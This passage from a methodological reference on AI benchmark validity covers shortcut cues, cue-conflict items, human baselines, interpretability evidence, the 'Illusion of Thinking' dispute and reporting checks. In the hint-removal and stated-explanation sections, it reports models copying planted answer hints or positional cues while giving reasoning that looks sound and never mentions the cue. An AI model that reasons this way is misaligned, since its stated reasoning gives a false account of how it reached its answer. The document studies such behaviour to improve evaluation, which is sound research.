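The audit may have been too strict. Statements that a language model confidently calls irrelevant are probably also easy for language models to ignore, so the filter could have removed fair but difficult problems. Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the statements and passed 36 percent, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 percent. The two models often disagreed, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero under either audit. Asking people to solve both versions would be a more independent check, because a statement that changes many people's answers is not clearly irrelevant.

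### Comparing drops with people's

People's scores can also reveal whether a change made the problem harder. Let M₀ and M₁ be a model's accuracy before and after the change, and H₀ and H₁ people's. The drop beyond what people show is

(M₀ − M₁) − (H₀ − H₁)

For GPT-4 on the grids with a moved blank, this is 33.3 − (−5.6), or 38.9 points. The second number is negative because people did slightly better on the changed version.

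Lewis and Mitchell's test of story analogies gives a much less clear result. The solver reads a story and picks which of two others has the same pattern of causes. They noticed that the correct story often matched the first one sentence by sentence, so they paraphrased it to remove that cue. GPT-4's accuracy then fell from 86 to 72 percent, but people's also fell, from 78 to 70 percent, so the drop isn't clear evidence that GPT-4 relied on the cue. The difference between the two drops amounts to about two of GPT-4's 36 answers.

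The order of the stories showed a clearer contrast between GPT-4 and people. GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second. People scored 78 percent either way.

Hodel and West used people's scores only to confirm that their altered puzzles were valid, not to decide whether GPT-3 could reason. This limit is sensible because people may find a change easy thanks to something other than reasoning, such as being able to glance back at a printed alphabet.

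### Common and rare answers

A changed problem often has a less familiar answer as well as a less familiar rule, and the unfamiliar answer alone can cause errors. *Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 paper by McCoy and colleagues, showed this with GPT-4. According to Mitchell's summary of the paper, the model made more errors when the right answer was text it was unlikely to have seen in training than on an equivalent task with a likelier answer.

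A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the prompt favours the right answer over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong answer is 5 times as common in ordinary text. The combined odds are 4 to 1 for the right answer, so the model is right 80 percent of the time. If the evidence from the prompt stays the same but the wrong answer is 50 times as common, the odds fall to 2 to 5, and the model is right only 29 percent of the time.

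Designers can test whether unfamiliar answers lower a model's score by keeping the rule fixed and varying how familiar the answer is. If the task is to reverse the order of the words in a list, "mat the on sat cat the" becomes an ordinary sentence, while "sat the mat cat on the" becomes "the on cat mat the sat". Both lists contain the same words and require the same steps. If a model does well on the first kind of list and badly on the second, then a lower score on tasks with an altered alphabet or an unusual number base may partly reflect unfamiliar answers rather than a failure to follow the new rule.

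## Testing how a model reached its answers

To find out whether a model exploits a cue, an evaluator needs a comparison where using the cue would give a different result from performing the intended operation. Some comparisons change the items, while others use the model's stated rule or its internal workings.

### Cue-conflict items

Cue-conflict items, on which the cue points to a wrong answer, can separate models that have the same overall score. In an invented example, a cue points to the right answer on 90 percent of a test's items. A model performs the operation correctly on 40 percent of the items, whatever the cue suggests, and follows the cue on the rest. Its expected score is

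0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94

The model is right on the conflict items only when it performs the operation, so it scores 40 percent on them. Another model might attempt the operation on every item and get 6 percent wrong for unrelated reasons. It would also score 94 percent overall, but about 94 percent on the conflict items too.

Existing tests usually have too few conflict items for this comparison. If the test in the example has 200 items, only 20 are conflict items, and a score of 40 percent on those 20 has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

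A low score on conflict items may also mean that they are harder, so the evaluator needs comparable items on which the cue is right. Suppose a model performs the operation on a share *s* of the items, follows the cue on a share *f*, and guesses among *k* options on the remaining share *g*. Its expected accuracy is

*s* + *f* + *g*/*k* where the cue is right, and

*s* + *g*/*k* where the cue is wrong.

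The difference is *f*, the share of items on which the model follows the cue. In the example, *f* is 100 − 40, or 60 percent. The estimate assumes that the model uses the same mix of strategies on both kinds of item, which is more plausible if the items are matched pairs.

### Word overlap

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known test of this kind. HANS tests whether a natural language inference model assumes that a hypothesis follows from a premise whenever the premise contains all of its words. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI's training data, the hypothesis follows in 2,158 examples with this word overlap and does not follow in 261, so the cue is right 89 percent of the time. A hypothesis-only test could not find this cue, because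 detecting the overlap requires both sentences.

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. In half of them, the hypothesis follows from the premise. The pairs covered three versions of the cue: the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order, an unbroken stretch of the premise, or a complete clause. Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly perfect when the hypothesis followed. When it did not, they mostly scored below 10 percent, though guessing would give 50. Scores that far below chance are strong evidence that the models relied on the cue, since a confused model would have scored near chance.

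The sentences were hard for people too. Online participants averaged 76 percent accuracy, but they did about equally well when the hypothesis followed (75 percent) and when it did not (77 percent), so difficulty alone did not lead them to rely on the cue.

BERT, one of the four models, scored 84 percent on MultiNLI but 0 percent on HANS pairs that swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". In separate grammar tests, BERT had done well on sentences that require telling subjects from objects. It probably had the information it needed but had not learned to use it for inference.

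Training on similar items makes a conflict test harder to interpret. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. When they repeated this with some sentence types left out, BERT handled several of the missing types but misjudged every passive sentence whose hypothesis did follow. The training data still contained many passive sentences whose hypothesis did not follow, so BERT may have replaced the old cue with a new one.

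These models are long out of date, and their scores are a poor guide to what current ones do.

### Shape and texture

Conflict items are informative only if the solver can recognise both cues. A widely used vision test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the skin of an elephant. If *n*_s answers match the shape and *n*_t match the texture, the model's shape preference is

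*n*_s / (*n*_s + *n*_t)

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that this test gives unstable estimates, partly because many of its images are unclear. They asked 88 people to identify the cues. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the textures retain colour and parts of the original outline.

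The ratio also doesn't measure how well a model recognises either cue. A model that identifies 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures has a shape preference of 80 percent, and so does a model that identifies 80 percent of the shapes and 20 percent of the textures. Restricting the labels a model can choose also distorts the results. Kim and colleagues tested a range of standard image classifiers and found an average accuracy of 4 percent for shape and 21 percent for texture when the models could use all their labels. With the restricted set, accuracy rose to 20 percent for shape and 30 percent for texture.

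Such problems may explain why studies using the test disagree. Among networks with the same design but different training, those biased toward texture classify ordinary photographs better, whereas those biased toward shape do better when the training is the same and the design varies.

Kim and colleagues' replacement test uses 6,000 images that each isolate one cue, and gives separate scores for shape and texture. Each score is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct label among all the model's labels, so a correct label ranked second scores 0.5. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test but almost no preference, at 0.49, on the new one.

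The new test better measures what a network can recognise, but it no longer includes a conflict between cues. A network might recognise both cues well and still follow texture whenever they conflict. Kim and colleagues also judged the test partly by whether its results matched their expectations about different training methods, which is weak support if those expectations were wrong. An evaluator could first check that a model recognises each cue alone, then combine the cues and report accuracy for each as well as the ratio.

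### Crossing cues

In a crossed design, every cue appears with every task. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) used one to test models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They trained each model on two tasks that involved picking up a bowl, each always shown from its own camera angle. They then swapped the angles, so the instruction indicated one task and the view suggested the other.

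Their *shortcut rate* is the percentage of crossed attempts in which the robot tries the task that matches the camera angle instead of the instruction. They counted an attempt as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first closed. The table shows averages over three training runs with the largest difference between camera angles.

| Model | Success with the usual angle | Success with the angles swapped | Shortcut rate |
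|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

SmolVLA failed 90 percent of the crossed attempts but never went for the wrong bowl. Its success rate alone would have made it look almost as dependent on the cue as π0. The unfamiliar combination evidently disrupted its movements without making it confuse the tasks. Only some of the four models exploited the cue, although all of them learned from the same demonstrations and could have done so.

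A model that resists one cue may still follow a stronger one. Using a physical robot, Gerigk and colleagues first paired each task with a cup colour, and SmolVLA-V1 had a shortcut rate of 17.5 percent. The rate rose to 100 percent when the background also matched the task. Each figure comes from 40 attempts by a single trained model.

### Adding an irrelevant header

A cue can also change what a model does without changing its final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, where running code is useful. They added an irrelevant header that looked like a web index label to every factual question. After training, they tested the model on maths problems with and without the header.

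On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, the model searched the web on 40.1 percent of problems with the header and 0.9 percent without it, an increase of 39.2 points. The increase was only 1.4 points for a model trained without headers. Accuracy barely changed, at 83.0 percent with the header and 84.4 percent without it, so an evaluator who scored only the answers would have missed nearly all of the effect.

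Yang and colleagues then tested whether any header would have the same effect. When they trained the model with headers that looked like computer code on the factual questions, needless searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points. The header's wording therefore seems to matter, as well as what it appeared with in training. How consistently a cue appears with search questions also seems to matter. With another cue, needless searches on a harder set of maths problems rose by 21.7 points when the cue always appeared with search questions, by about 12 points when it did so 80 or 90 percent of the time, and by at most about 2 points at 70 percent or less.

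The results also suggest that a model forms this kind of shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. Code-like headers on the maths problems did not clearly increase needless use of code, and the model had barely improved at maths during training. The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence comes from two kinds of task, one small model and one training run per condition.

### Removing a hint

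If the test already contains the suspected cue, the evaluator can take it out. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, gave hints to models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on difficult maths and code problems. One hint was a sentence in the prompt that attributed the correct answer to a Stanford professor. In another version, they trained the models on maths problems whose question number was the answer. They classified an answer as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it.

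This definition is reasonable on average but unreliable for a single answer. A model that solves a problem half the time, regardless of the hint, will be right with the hint and wrong without it in a quarter of comparisons. Running each version many times and comparing the success rates avoids this mistake. The definition can also err in the opposite direction, since a model that can solve a problem by itself may still have copied the hint. Giving it a wrong hint would reveal this.

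Zhang and colleagues also looked for a sign of shortcuts that does not require a second run. They interrupted the model after each step of its written reasoning, made it answer immediately, and measured how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. Shortcut answers tended to show high confidence early, before the written steps could have justified it. For one model, this measure ranked a random shortcut answer above a random honest one 78 to 93 percent of the time on maths and 64 to 77 percent on code; chance would be 50 percent. Early confidence in a single answer is ambiguous, because a model will also be confident early when a problem is easy for it.

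### Classifying the rules behind correct answers

Another approach is to ask the model to state its rule. In ConceptARC, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The benchmark has 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Beger and colleagues had models give both the finished grid and the rule, then sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the concept the task is about, an unintended rule fits the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples.

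In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the arbitrary numbers that stood for their colours, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but produced the wrong grid for the test input.

Such classifications require judgement, so one researcher classified each rule, another reviewed the classification, and the team discussed any disagreement. In a separate check, four people independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 84.8 percent of the time on average. Their average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect, was 0.70. This agreement is high enough to trust large differences between solvers, but not differences of a few points.

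The table shows the rules that accompanied correct grids. The models worked from the text version of the puzzles and could run code.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Unintended or incorrect rules made up 27 percent of o3's rules and 7 percent of people's, but this gap depends heavily on the human rules that could not be classified. The human figure would be 9 percent if those rules divided in the same proportions as the rest, and 26 percent, almost the same as o3's, if they were all unintended or incorrect.

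The classes predict performance. From the published percentages, we calculate that o3 produced the right grid about 96 percent of the time when its rule was intended and 55 percent when it was unintended. The unintended rules often failed on the next grid, so they were not just odd descriptions of the right change.

The grid score had the opposite problem when the models saw pictures, because they found the intended rule more often than they applied it correctly:

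| Model | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Many failures came from misreading the picture, such as getting the grid size wrong. These errors affected about half of o3's answers and more than three quarters of Gemini's. The models' performance overstated their competence in the text version and understated it in the picture version.

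The comparison with people has further limits. The human data came from an earlier study that recorded rules only for correct grids, so nobody knows how often people found the intended rule but drew the wrong grid. People also saw only pictures, and they might have noticed the same accidental numerical patterns as the models if they had worked from rows of numbers. The three models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

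A single run is also weak evidence of how a model approaches a particular task. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 tasks, without code. Overall accuracy was stable, but each model's rule stayed in the same class across all three runs on only 54 to 56 percent of the tasks.

### Five uses of one rule

A solver that understands a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested this with five probes on 400 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark that inspired ConceptARC. Each puzzle has one program that generates valid examples and another that checks answers, so no person has to judge the results. The model sees the same examples for each probe but gets each probe in a new conversation.

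| Probe | What the model has to do | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule | 57–79% |
| Classification | Decide which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule, with all five right | 42–84% |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | 65–88% |
| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | 69–88% |
| Inversion | Given a finished grid, find a starting grid that leads to it | 77–91% |

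A model gets credit for a puzzle only if it passes all five probes. The table compares this score with the ordinary one, averaged over two runs. The last column shows the product of the model's five separate accuracies, which is the expected score if passing each probe were independent of passing the others.

| Model | Ordinary score | All five probes | Product of the five accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
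| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

The scores fall by 25 to 52 points, partly because a model has to pass all five probes. A model that passed each probe 90 percent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. Every model passed all five more often than the product of its separate pass rates, as one would expect if some puzzles are easy in all five forms and others are hard in all five. The changes in ranking are more informative, because the same requirement applied to every model. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score but about matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the five probes.

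To control for the number of attempts, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Giving it each of the five probes once produced at least one failure in 25.5 percent of trials, while giving it a single probe five times did so in 20.2 percent. The difference is statistically significant, but repetition alone would have exposed most of the failures. Without constrained generation, the figures are 15.0 and 14.4 percent, so there is only weak evidence that varied probes reveal more than repeated ones.

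Beger, Yi and Mitchell also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The published counts imply that, even after writing a correct program, models went wrong on 7 percent of the pairs they classified, 16 percent of the pairs they invented and 10 percent of their inversions. Some of these errors may be slips in writing out a grid. When a model's program was correct but its answer to another probe was wrong, the two agreed in only 21.1 percent of cases. This figure can make the inconsistency look much more common than it is, because a fully correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer about the same rule.

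The team wrote 50 new puzzles to avoid contamination. On these, ordinary scores ranged from 17 to 64 percent, and only 1 to 8 percent of attempts passed all five probes. Team members checked that people could solve the new puzzles in the ordinary way, but nobody measured how often people pass all five probes. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drop comes from a shallow grasp of the rules and how much from the difficulty of the probes.

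The probes can also have shortcuts. Answering "invalid" to every pair passes the classification probe on 16 percent of the new puzzles, slightly above MiniMax M2.5's pass rate. When inventing or inverting a pair, models often gave the simplest valid example they could, which may require little understanding of the rule.

### Evidence from inside the model

*Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal workings. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that it could reveal faulty processes behind right answers, including shortcuts nobody had thought to test for. But they add that claims about internal workings must be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour, and that many current claims fail these standards.

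Their example is a translation model that gives a doctor a masculine pronoun or article, apparently because one unit in the network becomes active. If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, that unit could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first interpretation means that the model infers gender from profession. To decide between them, a researcher needs sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors, just as an evaluator needs conflict items. An interpretation can also fail outside the data that produced it. Lee and colleagues cite a feature associated with refusing requests, which researchers had identified in chat conversations but which did not carry over to ordinary web text.

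Gerigk and colleagues' robot study shows what internal evidence can add. For each attempt with swapped camera angles, they recorded the model's internal state *h* before it acted. They compared this with two averages from ordinary attempts, *c*_task for the same instruction and *c*_cue for the same camera angle. Their *action margin* is

m = (‖*h* − *c*_task‖ − ‖*h* − *c*_cue‖) / ‖*c*_task − *c*_cue‖

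where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two states. A positive margin means that the state is closer to the one associated with the camera angle. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angles, the margin closely tracked the shortcut rate, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

They then blocked information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time and measured how the margin changed. In the three models tested this way, the image pushed the state towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled it back in later layers, but this correction was weak or reversed in models prone to the shortcut. Because blocking intervenes in the process, it gives better evidence of cause than a correlation does. These results also help explain why models trained on the same demonstrations behaved so differently.

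Two of their other results show how internal measures can mislead. A new training method reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99 percent to 0, yet a simple classifier could still tell from the model's image data which task the camera angle belonged to. A classifier can therefore detect information that the model no longer follows, and layer-by-layer probes for rotation have the same limit. In another experiment, they penalised the models for attending to the image. The measured influence of the instruction on the internal state rose above 90 percent in every model, which on its own would have suggested that the problem was solved, but π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68 percent.

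### Checking a stated explanation

A model's stated rule is much easier to obtain than evidence from inside the model, and it is often informative. In the text version of ConceptARC, o3's rule accurately described the grid it produced in 98 percent of the cases checked, whether or not the grid was correct, and Claude Sonnet 4's did so in 92 percent. The rules were therefore probably related to the answers. But different rules can produce the same grid, and a model might settle on a grid first and then find a rule to fit it.

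Written reasoning has the same weakness. On NonsenseQA, the test made of random words, some models used the position of earlier right answers without mentioning it in their reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for shortcuts in the models' reasoning, and it did worse than the confidence measure in every setting. The comparison somewhat favours the confidence measure, because the researchers had tuned its threshold on similar examples, and a newer model might be better at this than GPT-4o. Still, a model can take its answer from a hint and give reasoning that looks sound.

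An evaluator can test a model's stated rule by using it to predict the model's answers to new problems. In the ConceptARC example, Gemini's stated rule was to remove the two smallest shapes, while the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom ones. The evaluator could keep the examples and add new test grids in which the top and bottom shapes are the largest. If the model removes the smallest shapes on most of these grids, its stated rule describes its behaviour well, though another process could still give the same answers. If it removes the top and bottom shapes, the stated rule described its behaviour poorly, and counting the original answer as a shortcut would have been a mistake.

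## Interpreting and reporting a score

A model can fail a control because of obstacles unrelated to the intended operation. Evaluators need to rule these out before they report that the model lacks the ability.

### Demands that hide an ability

Psychologists call these obstacles *task demands*. Babies younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget concluded from this that they do not know hidden objects still exist. As Mitchell recounts, many later researchers think these babies do know, but forget about the toy or cannot coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

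Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for a similar effect in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each of four abilities with a more demanding method and a less demanding one. For grammar, the example mentioned earlier, models generally did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of two sentences than when they asked the models which sentence was more correct.

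For two of the other abilities, solving digit grids and answering trick questions, Hu and Frank compared writing out an answer with choosing from a list. They measured the gap between the two methods in log-odds:

gap = log [*a*_low / (1 − *a*_low)] − log [*a*_high / (1 − *a*_high)]

where *a*_low and *a*_high are the accuracies with low and high demands. The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, significantly so for every ability except the trick questions. A demanding format can therefore make a small model look further behind a large one than it is. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

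Such a gap can come from guessing rather than hidden ability. On the trick questions, the list contained only the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so a model guessing at random would get half of them right, but almost none if it had to write the answer out. The grammar comparison is cleaner because guessing gives 50 percent in both formats, but its trend with model size was only just significant (p = 0.046). Offering a list of answers can also bring back the cues that the designer removed, so the least demanding format is not always best.

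### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about false failures in AI began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present.

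Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design for the reported failures. The strongest objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet the original study counted models as failing those puzzles. Lawsen also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions ran into output limits, and that models sometimes stopped early on purpose. Several models nearly always succeeded when asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, though Lawsen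 acknowledged running too few trials for firm conclusions.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable puzzles and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the collapse came well inside the output limits, and Lawsen's own figures support this. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but most models had collapsed before nine. The recorded failures were also wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, so stopping early does not explain them. They added that standard solutions are probably in the training data, so a model could recite the program without being able to work through the puzzle.

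A sudden collapse in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because one wrong move makes the whole solution wrong. A solver with the same 99 percent chance of getting each move right, independently, at every puzzle size would solve 73 percent of five-disk puzzles, 28 percent of seven-disk puzzles and 8 percent of eight-disk puzzles.

However, a constant error rate does not fit all the results. If the first mistake typically comes around move 50, a solver with a constant error rate should finish only about half to two thirds of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those, so it must have made mistakes at a higher rate on the larger puzzles.

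### Later tests

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so it didn't need to give long answers. It still began to fail at about eight disks, so output length cannot fully explain the failures.

Their River Crossing results support the critics. Given only solvable puzzles, the model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat that holds two, an 11-move puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, so not all reasoning models share that failure.

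In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. This task requires no planning, and most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With written reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single response, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

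Sinha and colleagues argue that the Hanoi collapse was a failure of execution, not of reasoning. In the original experiments, giving the models the solution algorithm did not improve their scores, which fits this view. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the same result as evidence of a reasoning failure, because they count following logical steps as part of reasoning. The experiment cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what the claim was. I think the Hanoi results support the narrow claim that those models could not reliably carry out a few hundred dependent steps, but provide little evidence about whether they could find a solution.

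Even that limit depends on the setup. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that broke the 20-disk puzzle into small steps and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. This result is evidence about the whole system, not about a model answering alone.

The dispute has continued with newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found steep drops. They expected performance to fall gradually if a model was really reasoning and abruptly if it was matching patterns. But the formula for compounding errors, which their paper also gives, predicts a steep drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. They also did not raise the token budget for harder puzzles, so the models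 may have failed some of them because they ran out of tokens.

### Checks before reporting a failure

Before testing any model, the designer should confirm that every item has a solution. A short search program would have found the impossible River Crossing puzzles. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoided both main objections by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which is solvable at any size, and stopping at eight disks.

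The most useful control is a version of the task that needs the same reading and output but not the intended operation. For the Tower of Hanoi, an evaluator could supply a correct list of 255 moves in ordinary sentences and ask the model to rewrite it in the required format. A model that cannot do this would fail the puzzle however well it planned. The control has to be as long as the real task, because a model that can copy seven moves may still fail to write out 255. Bean and colleagues also recommend testing any demanding format separately and allowing retries.

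The Sudoku results from Utsho and colleagues show where such a control would help. Only two of the six models passed the easiest level, none passed a harder one, and any formatting mistake counted as a failure. The models may have been bad at Sudoku or had trouble with a grid written as a string of 81 characters. Asking them to copy out a completed grid would have helped separate these explanations.

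A human baseline is informative only if people get the same format and aids as the model. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, moving eight real disks is much easier than typing the 255 moves from memory. If people also do badly in the model's format, the format probably explains part of the model's low score.

The evaluator should then sort the errors by type. *TopoBench* (2026) did this for 900 attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at topology puzzles, using another model to label the failures. In 464 of the 592 failures, DeepSeek openly gave up. These attempts averaged about 42,000 tokens, compared with 22,000 for correct ones. Too little reasoning is therefore an unlikely explanation, although harder puzzles lead to both longer attempts and giving up more often.

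The answer format can make errors easier to sort. *LEAD* (2026) has models write both their next move and the position it leads to. A grader can then tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks.

### What to report, with a worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model can recognise an unfamiliar cube figure after it has been rotated. The test has 300 items, each with a target and four options. The evaluator has also written 100 matched pairs, in which the same four options appear with two different targets. The table shows what the report should contain, with invented results for a model that does well.

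| What to report | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Claim | Recognises an unfamiliar cube figure after a turn in depth |
| Permitted input and tools | Pictures only; written notes but no code |
| Chance level | 25% |
| Best partial-input score | 30%, from a model trained on the options without the target |
| Full score, with 95% interval | 90% (87 to 93%) |
| Matched pairs with both answers right | 82 of 100, where guessing would give about 6 |
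| Control with the same layout but no turn | 97% |
| People, same format | 93% |
| Errors | 22 of 30 were mirror foils |

The partial-input score needs interpreting first. If every answer were a guess, the standard error of the score would be

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 300) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. A score of 30 percent is two standard errors above chance, which would happen by luck less than 3 percent of the time. If the evaluator tried five independent probes and reported the best, though, luck would produce a score that high about 13 percent of the time. The report should therefore say how many probes the evaluator tried.

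If the cue is real, it reveals the answers to about 7 percent of the items, based on the formula from the start of this reference, accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. Given the probe's margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 14 percent.

This hardly matters when the full score is 90 percent. Even if the model used the cue on every item where it works, it would still have to solve about 86 percent of the remaining items some other way and guess on the others. The matched pairs also make a hidden cue in the options an unlikely explanation. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of answering each item correctly, it would get both answers right in 81 percent of pairs, and this model did so in 82 percent. If it had done so in only 40 percent, the evaluator should have suspected that the main test contained a cue the probe had missed.

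The model can recognise these figures after the rotations tested. The score does not show that it does so by rotating them, since it might compare their parts in some other way. The errors suggest that its main difficulty is telling a figure from its mirror image.

Suppose the full score is 35 percent. This is four standard errors above chance, so the model is not just guessing, and a report that gave only the chance level could present it as a modest success. But it is only 5 points above the score achievable from the options alone. Suppose an item-by-item comparison shows that only the model was right on 70 items and only the probe on 55. If neither were better, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five. A slightly stronger probe might also close the gap. The score is therefore no evidence that the model can perform the operation.

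A low score on rotated figures is evidence that the model cannot perform mental rotation only if the model does well on the control, where the figures are not turned. If it scores 97 percent on the control, it can read the pictures and answer in the right format, so the rotation is causing the failures. If it scores 40 percent, it can barely match identical figures, and the test provides no evidence about rotation. The evaluator should then report the result as inconclusive and fix the pictures or the format before testing again.

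### How often benchmarks report these checks

Few benchmark papers report this much. Bean and colleagues' review gives the best available figures, although it covers papers published only up to 2024:

| What the paper included | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A human baseline | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
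| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. About half the papers offered evidence of construct validity, but this could be as little as an argument that the tasks resemble real work. The review's results include no figure for partial-input tests or matched pairs.

Missing uncertainty estimates matter most when a benchmark divides its items into small groups. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) has 15 puzzles of each kind and acknowledges that it reports single runs without confidence intervals. GPT-5.2 solved 5 of the 15 Sudoku puzzles (33.3 percent). A 95 percent confidence interval for that score runs from about 15 to 58 percent, so it would be hard to tell whether another model that solved 7 was better.

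### Repeating the audit

A benchmark can pass every check at release and become easier to exploit later. If a program generates the items, anyone with access to it can produce unlimited training data with the same patterns. On VSI-Bench, training on such data raised a model's score almost as much without the video as with it.

Scores can also rise because of how the designer selected the items. *What does your benchmark actually measure?* describes a designer who tests a model that solves 70 percent of the candidate items and keeps only the 30 percent it fails. That model scores zero when the benchmark launches. Another model of the same ability, whose errors fell on unrelated items, would score 70 percent. Real models share many of their errors, so the jump would be smaller, but some of it would still come from the selection.

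There is no standard interval for repeating an audit, and a fixed schedule would probably miss the times when one is most needed. I would repeat the partial-input tests whenever someone releases training data from the same generator, scores jump, or a clearly stronger model becomes available as a probe. For a benchmark in active use, that could mean several times a year, and the stress test described earlier takes few enough resources to run that often. The same blog post recommends giving a coding agent the benchmark's code and data and asking it how to raise scores without the intended ability.

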